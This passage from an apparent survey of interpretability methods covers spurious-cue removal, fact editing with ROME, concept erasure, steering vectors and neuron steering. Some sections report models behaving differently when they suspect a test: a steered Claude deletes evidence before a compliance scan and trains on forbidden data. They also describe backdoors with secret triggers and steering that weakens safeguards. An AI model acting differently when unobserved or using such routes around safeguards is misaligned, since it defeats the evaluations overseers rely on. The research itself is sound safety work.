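The keyword classifier in the table is a strong alternative. Someone lists 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The method measures how similar each biography's internal vector is to each word's vector, then trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. It also needs no gender labels, and it doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

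Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, and added two methods. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a small number of autoencoder features. CircuitLasso, their own method, ranks the features in a single layer by their weights in a regression that predicts the label and penalises the use of many features. A person then picks out the gender features, as in SHIFT. These are the accuracies on profession:

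| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Sparse probing | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

SHIFT's lead over the keyword classifier shrank from 9.8 percentage points in the smallest model to 1.3 in the largest. On the worst group in Gemma-2-9B, the keyword classifier scored slightly higher than SHIFT, with 91.5% against 90.3%. For a classifier built on a model of that size, it would be sensible to try writing 20 keywords first.

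The results also suggest that a circuit may not be necessary. CircuitLasso did at least as well as SHIFT on profession without tracing causal effects through the model, and in Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the time a person spends reading features. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy on profession in Pythia from 59% to 88% by removing gender features from autoencoders throughout the model, but reached 90% with a single autoencoder of a newer type, applied to one layer. Success seems to depend on having features that a person can read. Crowdworkers recruited by Marks and colleagues rated the interpretability of the features most important to the Pythia classifier at an average of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons.

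Neither comparison includes deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training. That would be an obvious first step when the cue is this visible.

### From an experiment to a benchmark

A method that needs a person to read features is slow to repeat, so Karvonen and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead. They gave it the five passages that activated each feature most and the words the feature promoted, and it rated how closely the feature was related to each concept. Its ratings agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It tended to miss features that were related to a concept.

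The team also tried leaving the judge out altogether. They trained a second classifier to predict gender and removed the features that contributed most to it. This faster version became a standard test called Spurious Correlation Removal when Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included it in a set of eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders. The score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on the wanted label − accuracy before)

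so 1 means that removal recovered everything the spurious cue had cost. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores about 0.86 in Pythia and 0.30 in Gemma, since the benchmark doesn't retrain the classifier.

SHIFT was interesting because it did not need labels for the unwanted cue, but the benchmark uses gender labels to choose the features. It tests whether an autoencoder separates gender from profession, so a good score is only weak evidence that a person could find an unlabelled cue.

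The measure may not test even that very well. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built artificial data from known features, so the comparison could include a perfect autoencoder. With ten features removed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because it needs to lose only one feature and removing nine more does damage. With 50 or more features removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse. In a real model, scores sometimes fell during training. Chanin advises researchers to stop using the measure, though *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still used it six months later.

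The audit means that a higher benchmark score is poor evidence that an autoencoder would make SHIFT work better, but it does not affect the accuracies in the original experiment.

### When the cue is unknown, subtle or mixed with the wanted one

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for removing cues that nobody has identified beforehand. In their experiment, however, they had built the training data around gender, so they knew what to look for. A blind test, in which the judge doesn't know the hidden cue, would be much more convincing.

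Sparse autoencoders may help users find unwanted cues they didn't already suspect. *Position* (2025) argues that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations, than to acting on known ones. A list of 67 readable features could well help someone notice a cue they hadn't thought of. By contrast, *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features that make a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers) favour certain formatting. It finds those features by generating pairs of answers that differ in format, so the user has to suspect formatting in advance.

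Unknown cues can also be addressed without sparse autoencoders. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that alters images to change a classifier's answer, then has a teacher judge whether the change was relevant. The method doesn't require the cue to be identified in advance, and it outperformed other correction methods on five datasets.

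Subtle cues are harder to remove with SHIFT, because the judge can only remove what the autoencoder has turned into a recognisable feature. Pronouns are easy to recognise, but a difference in writing style between two sources of biographies might not be. Anything in the error terms also stays in the classifier. In Gemma, Marks and colleagues left in some features that are active mainly on the token marking the start of a text. These features can strongly affect the output, but nobody could tell what they meant.

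A cue can also be spread over many features, each too weak to be on the list. Karvonen and colleagues found that benchmark scores fell for most types of autoencoder as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They suggest that larger autoencoders split a concept into narrower pieces, so removing a fixed number of features removes less of the concept. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together, was an exception, and its scores generally improved with size in Gemma-2-2B. These results are only weak evidence, given Chanin's findings about the measure.

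When the unwanted cue is mixed with the wanted one, removing the unwanted cue also removes some of the wanted one. In the SHIFT experiment, the neurons most responsible for predicting gender also helped to predict profession, and removing them from Gemma lowered accuracy on profession from 67.7% to 65.1%. Features separate gender from profession better than neurons do, but not necessarily cleanly. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that autoencoders with too few features blend concepts that tend to occur together, as a spurious cue and the wanted one do. Some features may be ambiguous even when the autoencoder works well. A feature for maternity wards, for instance, would carry information about both gender and nursing, and the judge would have to keep or remove all of it.

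*MANCE* (2026) uses a stricter test of whether removing one attribute also removes others. After erasing one of 40 attributes from a model's representation of face photographs, it checks the five other attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. The SHIFT experiment checked only profession, so removing gender may also have erased other information correlated with it in biographies.

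## Editing a model at the place where a behaviour was located

SHIFT switches features off each time the classifier runs and doesn't change the language model's weights. A permanent correction has to change the weights, preferably only the ones responsible for the fault. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to edit facts this way. They looked for the part of a model that recalls the Space Needle's location, then changed a single weight matrix so that the model placed it in Paris. The edit worked, but later research cast doubt on whether the search had helped them choose where to edit.

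### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. Run the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save the internal values. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The model can no longer tell what the subject is and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved value at one token and one layer.

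effect of a value = P(Seattle, with noise and the value restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Late layers at the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected just before the model answers. More surprisingly, so did middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where MLPs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

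"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that the middle MLP layers take in a subject and output the facts the model has stored about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting one fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) The key k is the list of neuron activations that the subject of a fact produces. The layer multiplies k by a matrix W and adds the result, the value Wk, to the residual stream. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that the subject's key produces a different value.

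For the Space Needle, the edit works like this:

1. Put 50 short random texts in front of "The Space Needle", record the activations at the last token of the name each time, and average them. This gives k.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
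3. Change W to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now outputs the new value for the Space Needle. For another subject with key q, the output becomes

W′q = Wq + (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If the last fraction is 0.05, that subject's output shifts 5% as much as the Space Needle's. The outputs for subjects with very different keys hardly change.

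Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as this one. The table shows results for GPT-J. The first two columns of figures show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The third shows how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Same wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
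|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Only ROME did well on all three. But changing one fact affects others, and the edit doesn't specify how, so what the edited model writes about them is guesswork. After GPT-2 XL was edited to make medicine Pierre Curie's field, it wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine.

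ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so the second statement needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to make many changes. They later developed MEMIT to edit many facts at once.

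### Whether tracing shows which layer to edit

Meng and colleagues found that, on average across many facts, tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits there generalised best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the same held for individual facts. If it did, and tracing placed one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the first should be easiest to edit in layer 5 and the second in layer 17.

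"Does Localization Inform Editing?" took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. It scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. It scored each layer by the fraction of the lost probability that came back when tracing restored that layer. For example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut GPT-J's probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so a layer that brought it back to 46.2% would score 0.5. In practice, tracing restored five adjacent layers at a time.

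At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in scores for tracing to predict. This is a reason for caution about the result, but the result also held for other measures of success, including whether edits carried over to new wordings and left similar subjects unaffected.

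The same result held for other kinds of edit. Hase and colleagues tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is the edit closest to what tracing measures. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

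Both sets of results can be right because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 normally supply "Seattle". An edit in layer 6 can add a signal for "Paris" strong enough to outweigh them, even though layer 6 never held the original fact. Tracing finds where the model carries the information, but this does not by itself show where an edit will change the answer. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, there is little reason to expect each fact to have one best layer to edit.

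Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But Hase and colleagues conclude that a successful edit at some location is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there, which matters for many experiments in this field. Despite this, researchers have continued to use tracing to choose a layer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) did so in a toy model with only two layers, where tracing pointed to the first.

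### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute the problem to the kind of localisation it uses. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, which they argue favours components that extract a fact late in the computation and format it to fit the prompt. Changing those components can block one route to the fact while leaving it accessible through others. They therefore targeted the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up.

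They found these layers in two ways. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at every layer and chose the layers where the probes rapidly got better at predicting the sport. For CounterFact, they first used path patching to find the components that directly raise the correct answer's logit, then looked for the MLPs that feed those components.

They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Instead of ROME's formula, they used fine-tuning restricted to the chosen components, with the loss

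λ₁ · error on the new answers + λ₂ · error on facts to keep + λ₃ · error on ordinary text

The lookup layers, the components chosen by tracing, and a random selection all had the same number of parameters, so any difference in results had to come from the location.

In the most revealing test, the model had to recall the edited facts in a multiple-choice format not used in training. When the researchers changed the sport of individual athletes, edits to the lookup layers carried over to this format better than any other edits, by more than 40 percentage points. The advantage was small when they changed every athlete in one sport to golf. On CounterFact, lookup edits again carried over best, and they affected similar facts slightly less than other edits did.

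Guo and colleagues also tried to restore the old facts by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Using probes, they could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits guided by tracing, even though the model no longer gave it as the answer.

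The probe result is less independent than it looks, since the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers for sports. The retraining result comes from only one task, because the old facts were too easy to recover in one of the others and too hard in the rest. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence because they appeared on both datasets and didn't depend on a probe.

This reply is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found. They mainly tested whether a model gives the new answer to a prompt or a rewording of it, and an edit in almost any layer can achieve that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer can still be recovered, which depends heavily on where the edit is made. The choice of layer may not matter much for correcting an outdated fact, but it could matter a great deal for removing dangerous knowledge from a model whose weights are public, and a 20%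 recovery might still be too high in that case.

### Erasing a whole concept

Removing a subject such as uranium by editing facts would require listing every fact the model stores about it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces PISCES, a method that removes the features representing the concept. SHIFT also removes features, but PISCES does so by editing the weights, so someone who downloads the model can't simply turn the change off.

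Researchers usually apply a sparse autoencoder to an MLP layer's whole output. PISCES applies it to the fixed vector that each neuron contributes, to see which features the neuron writes whenever it is active. It then works as follows:

1. Find features that promote or suppress words connected with the concept, such as names from the Harry Potter books. A person checks the list.
2. For each of these features, find the neuron vector that contains the most of it, and select every vector that contains at least a fraction τ of that maximum.
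3. In the selected vectors, set the feature to −μ times the maximum, rebuild the vector and put it back in the model. A larger μ gives a stronger edit.

The method doesn't edit every vector containing the feature, because each rebuilt vector has a small error and the errors add up, so traces of the concept can remain.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked each edited model 50 open-ended questions about the concept the edit was meant to remove. They also tested it on similar topics and on MMLU. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B, as percentages of the unedited model's accuracy. AlphaEdit is a later method for editing facts, and ELM and RMU are fine-tuning methods for unlearning.

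| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |

PISCES was no better than ELM at erasing the concept, given margins of error of over four points, but it did much less damage to related knowledge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that it resisted relearning 28 to 38% better than existing methods. Like SHIFT, PISCES depends on the autoencoder having coherent features for the concept.

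Fact editing can do a lot of harm when it has to cover a whole subject. In the MEMIT and AlphaEdit rows, both methods reduced the model's general knowledge score by over 40%. Barez and colleagues agree that ROME and MEMIT have substantial side effects, but say that AlphaEdit and another recent method, CrispEdit, have largely reduced them. That may be true for the separate facts these methods were designed to change, but AlphaEdit did hardly better than MEMIT at editing a whole subject.

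Editing facts in stages can work as well as editing them all at once, at least on a small scale. When Guo and colleagues changed 64 CounterFact facts in four batches of 16, the edits carried over to multiple-choice questions slightly better than when they changed them all at once. But they used restricted fine-tuning, and 64 facts is very few for a model in regular use.

Barez and colleagues also warn that people could use precise editing to plant misinformation that is hard to detect. As an example of benign use, they describe a hypothetical backdoor in which a secret trigger makes a model reveal an administrator's password, and ROME removes the association. The engineer must already know the trigger to make this repair. An engineer who knows it could also block it before it reaches the model, but that would not protect copies that other people run themselves.

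### Repairing insecure code

Insecure code is a more realistic target for editing than the location of the Space Needle. Language models often write such code, but Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, says that the same models can identify and explain the flaw when asked. If so, more training on secure code may be the wrong remedy, because the model already has the knowledge but doesn't use it while writing.

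Sandoval and coauthors traced this failure to the final layer. In their account, information about the risk is present from the early layers but has no effect until the end, where the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted code overrides it. They made a steering vector for each type of vulnerability and added it at the point of failure. In the best case, this reduced insecure code by 74% with almost no extra computation, and they report that it preserved general code quality.

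Sandoval (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, argues for such repairs in general because retraining changes billions of parameters to fix a behaviour whose cause nobody has located, and can damage other abilities. But Sandoval also expects that many unsafe behaviours won't be confined to one layer, and the single-layer explanation of this one may not hold across models. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, found that signs of a vulnerability can be spread over many layers and become harder to detect near the output. The models they trained using information from several layers produced secure and correct code 11.9% more often on average than strong alternatives.

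Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared repairing a model at a located site with retraining and prompting. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B, covering five types of vulnerability. To find the relevant attention heads, they used probes to identify where the difference between safe and vulnerable code was readable, and set one head at a time to zero to see which heads affected the model's preference for the safe version.

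The two rankings were unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. Adding the same kind of safety vector at the heads with the largest causal effects reduced the share of vulnerable programs by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 9 points at the heads where safety was most readable. So locating a behaviour by its causal effect helped here, unlike in Hase and colleagues' experiments. Yan and Yao measured causal effects for only the 256 of 1,024 heads with the best probe scores, so they may have missed more important ones.

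The safety vector often made the programs stop working. To counter this, Yan and Yao computed a second vector from the difference between safe programs that worked and safe programs that didn't. They added it at the heads that mattered most for correctness, which were mostly different from the heads used for the safety vector. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of programs with the vulnerability, and the second is the percentage that did what the prompt asked.

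| Vulnerability | Unaltered | Fine-tuned | Prompt with hints | Safety vector | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 25.7 / 52.9 | 21.4 / 51.4 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 15.7 / 86.3 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 25.5 / 13.7 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 19.6 / 51.0 | 9.8 / 33.3 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
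| Unsafe loading of data | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 45.1 | 11.8 / 15.7 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |
| Average | 41.9 / 57.7 | 37.3 / 44.7 | 16.8 / 40.1 | 21.1 / 51.6 | 15.8 / 65.2 |

A prompt that lists common pitfalls made the code almost as secure as the two vectors did, but the code worked much more often with the vectors. The vectors also helped in Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, where they reduced four of the five types of vulnerability and left the other unchanged, and more of the programs worked for all but one type.

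The averages combine very different results for the five types of vulnerability. Most of the benefit came from reducing cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in someone else's browser, and unsafe loading of data. The vectors barely reduced path traversal, where a program can open files it shouldn't, and they lowered the number of working programs for that type. Each type had only 51 to 70 test questions, and the combined improvement in security and correctness was statistically clear for three of the five.

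Yan and Yao also chose the best settings for each type on the test questions. With settings chosen on separate data, the vectors still beat the unaltered model on four types. Yan and Yao relied mainly on another language model to judge correctness. Unit test results, available for three types, mostly matched its judgements, though they also showed somewhat fewer working programs for cross-site scripting.

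The comparison with fine-tuning is less even than it appears in the table. A single model was fine-tuned on 5,000 programs to avoid all five vulnerabilities, while the vectors, the number of heads and the strengths differed for each type of vulnerability. A working tool wouldn't know in advance which vulnerability the model was about to introduce, so it would have to predict the likely one or apply several sets of vectors at once. Sandoval lists as an open question whether such vectors would interfere with one another.

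## Steering with internal directions and single neurons

Steering, as with Yan and Yao's safety vectors, is closer to a usable control than most interventions on circuits because it works on new text without requiring the correct answer in advance. Anthropic has used steering to examine a production model before release.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The usual recipe starts with prompts that differ in one respect. One might present a scene as fiction and the other present it as real. Researchers run both kinds, save the residual stream h at the same layer and position each time, and subtract:

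v = average h for the first kind − average h for the second kind

Whatever the prompts have in common mostly cancels out. To steer, they run the model on new text and replace h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the first kind of prompt, and a negative α towards the second. A function vector is added to the stream in the same way, but it represents a task, while v more often represents a tone, a topic or an attitude.

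The main difficulty is choosing α. A value that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large turns the output into nonsense, because the same vector is added whatever the text is about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h has a length of 100 and v a length of 10. The added vector is a tenth as long as h when α = 1, and twice as long when α = 20. The next layer rescales its input to a standard size, so with α = 20 the information already in h shrinks to less than half its former strength (if v is at right angles to h). Researchers usually find a workable value by trial and error.

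Changing a steering vector's strength, α, can change which task it steers a model toward, as Hewitt (2026) shows in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, one of them writing in a negative tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third one. These vectors were trained specifically to produce these effects, so ordinary steering vectors may rarely act this way. Hewitt replies that nobody has explained why an average of internal values should count as more natural than a trained vector. At the least, testing a vector at one strength gives weak evidence about what it does at another, and testing two vectors separately gives weak evidence about what their sum does.

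Training can also replace the contrasting prompts. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that a vector trained on one example can change a behaviour, such as making up information, on many other inputs.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness

Safety tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report released with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to find out how much this mattered. In one set of 100 artificial scenarios, each with an opportunity to do something unethical, the model never acted unethically, but it remarked over 80% of the time that it might be in a test. Anthropic wanted to know what the model would do if its internal representation of being tested were weaker.

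The researchers chose 14 vectors that might carry this representation:

- Four were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests during training. Their labels included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety".
- Six were other features, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers found some of these by looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test.
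- Four came from pairs of prompts. One pair described a fictional scenario and a real one, and another described an assistant undergoing testing and an assistant talking to a user. The researchers subtracted the model's internal values at the last token of each prompt.

They then steered against one vector at a time, at every token. They set the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect while keeping the model coherent, and used a classifier to discard garbled responses.

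| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the artificial scenarios, but their effect on misbehaviour was much less consistent. The highest misbehaviour rate was 8 to 9%, but most vectors gave rates between 1 and 5% or had no effect.

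The most important control used ten random sparse autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. Steering against them reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour. This makes it unlikely that the strength of the steering alone explains the result, and it partly addresses the concern that the 9% figure is simply the highest of 14 attempts. The control is less exact for the four vectors made from prompts, because Anthropic didn't standardise their lengths. For the research test, "a few per cent" means one or a few responses out of 50, which is weak evidence.

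One response shows why the result is hard to interpret. The model played an assistant that had shared a company's techniques with students and had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it deleted the files. Anthropic mentions two possible explanations. The unsteered model may have recognized the test without mentioning it. Alternatively, steering may have made the model carry out whatever actions were available without much thought. The steered model didn't reason about the deletion, whereas models that misbehave in such scenarios normally do.

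The vector for "this is a test" could also include some of a direction for "behave ethically". Steering against it would then increase misbehaviour by suppressing the ethical direction, whether or not the model's belief that it is being tested affects its conduct. Anthropic can't rule this out, though neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct.

In a second experiment, another model acted as an auditor and used 50 different instructions to draw Sonnet 4.5 into longer exchanges. The researchers had to steer less strongly to keep the model coherent. Even so, steering against "Fake or suspicious content", or against the difference between fiction and reality, increased several kinds of worrying behaviour much more than steering with random features did. In one exchange, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while acknowledging that this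 broke the rules. Across the exchanges, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue harmful aims of its own.

An earlier version of the model, saved partway through training, was more sensitive to steering. In some cases, steering raised its rate of misbehaviour above Claude Sonnet 4's, while the final version stayed below that rate. Some of the improvement between the two versions therefore seems to be real and not due to the model recognising tests.

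Steering shows what a direction can do when it is artificially changed, which may differ from its role in normal operation. Anthropic collected 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version and tested whether four of the features predicted which were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. They probably matter in normal operation, but they account for only a small part of the variation.

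The researchers also tried a method that needs no direction. They sampled text using

amplified logits = new model's logits + α × (new model's logits − old model's logits)

which exaggerates whatever has changed between two models. With Sonnet 4 as the old model, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier. It also became blunter with users who had their facts wrong, which nobody was looking for.

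### Test awareness in later audits

Anthropic also included a section on inhibiting these representations in a later system card. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors also used a tool that reads internal values without changing them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an internal vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the team corroborated its audit findings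 with other methods. Researchers could use such descriptions to decide what to steer against. For Sonnet 4.5, they had decided this partly through ad hoc searches of features.

### Prompts as the baseline

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models, scoring each method from 0 to 2 on how well it makes the model express a given concept. Prompting and fine-tuning beat most of the steering methods, including steering with sparse autoencoder features. This is a strong reason not to use steering for an ordinary change of topic or style when the user can write the prompt.

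In reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It tests two layers of only one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using material from several Stack Exchange forums, so its results are better evidence that AxBench underrated the features than that they are generally the best choice. Hewitt's reply is that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences between averages and damage text quality less. If so, comparisons that use only the simplest vectors underestimate what steering can do.

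Another improvement is to vary the strength with the text. Instead of a fixed α, the push can depend on the current activations x:

change to the output = (s · x)v

A "sensing vector" s determines how much of the steering vector v to add for each input x. An engineer can build this into a weight matrix W by adding vsᵀ to it, because (W + vsᵀ)x equals Wx + (s · x)v. ROME's edits have the same form.

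*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) found this pattern in a case that many people had taken for something new. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the math performance of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that changed some of its weights. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra generated short artificial texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and altered the MLP output matrices at selected places. ZhiW shows that this edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the activations. Training the sensing vector improved the results further. Astra's artificial texts also gave a much better direction than the small model's own answers, so the choice of contrasting examples can matter a good deal.

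Preventing looping suits steering better than the tasks in AxBench do. Looping is a fault in how the model works through a problem, and a model this small may struggle to follow an instruction not to repeat itself. Yan and Yao's comparison of their vectors with a prompt full of hints also supports this view.

### Hidden behaviours and unknown triggers

Anyone with access to a model's internal values can also use such directions and neurons to weaken its safeguards. A modified model downloaded from a stranger might also contain a backdoor whose trigger the user doesn't know.

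In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off such backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took a direction from a probe built on six general questions, a method that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to detect models of this kind. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for this direction.

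The probe, too, could read a property but gave no control over it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, so reports that steering left "general ability" intact are somewhat suspect if they rest on such tests.

### Steering with one neuron

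The fixed vector w that an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream can serve as a steering vector, changing the residual stream state h to h′ = h + αw. This requires neither contrasting prompts nor a sparse autoencoder.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activate each one most, automatically written descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron's output vector represents in the model. This required no labelled examples or training. The chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

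The difference between the two results makes sense because a detector has to respond to all the ways a text can be harmful, and one neuron responds to only some of them. Steering only requires the neuron to push the model in a suitable direction.

A neuron's function can be clearer from its output than from its inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which activates on two subjects that seem unrelated. It adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel, but the neuron's automated description doesn't mention John. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs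 keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to choose where to steer.

Most neurons don't change a given answer in any interesting way when pushed alone. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B once up and once down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

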